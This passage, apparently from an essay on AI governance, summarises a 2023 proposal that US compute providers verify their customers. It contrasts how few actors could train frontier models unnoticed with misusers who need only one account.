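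An older proposal also targeted a small group of customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power for AI to verify their clients, partly to close loopholes in export controls. The paper does not test whether such checks work. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few customers could do it unnoticed, whereas someone who wants to misuse a finished model may need only one account and a few useful answers.
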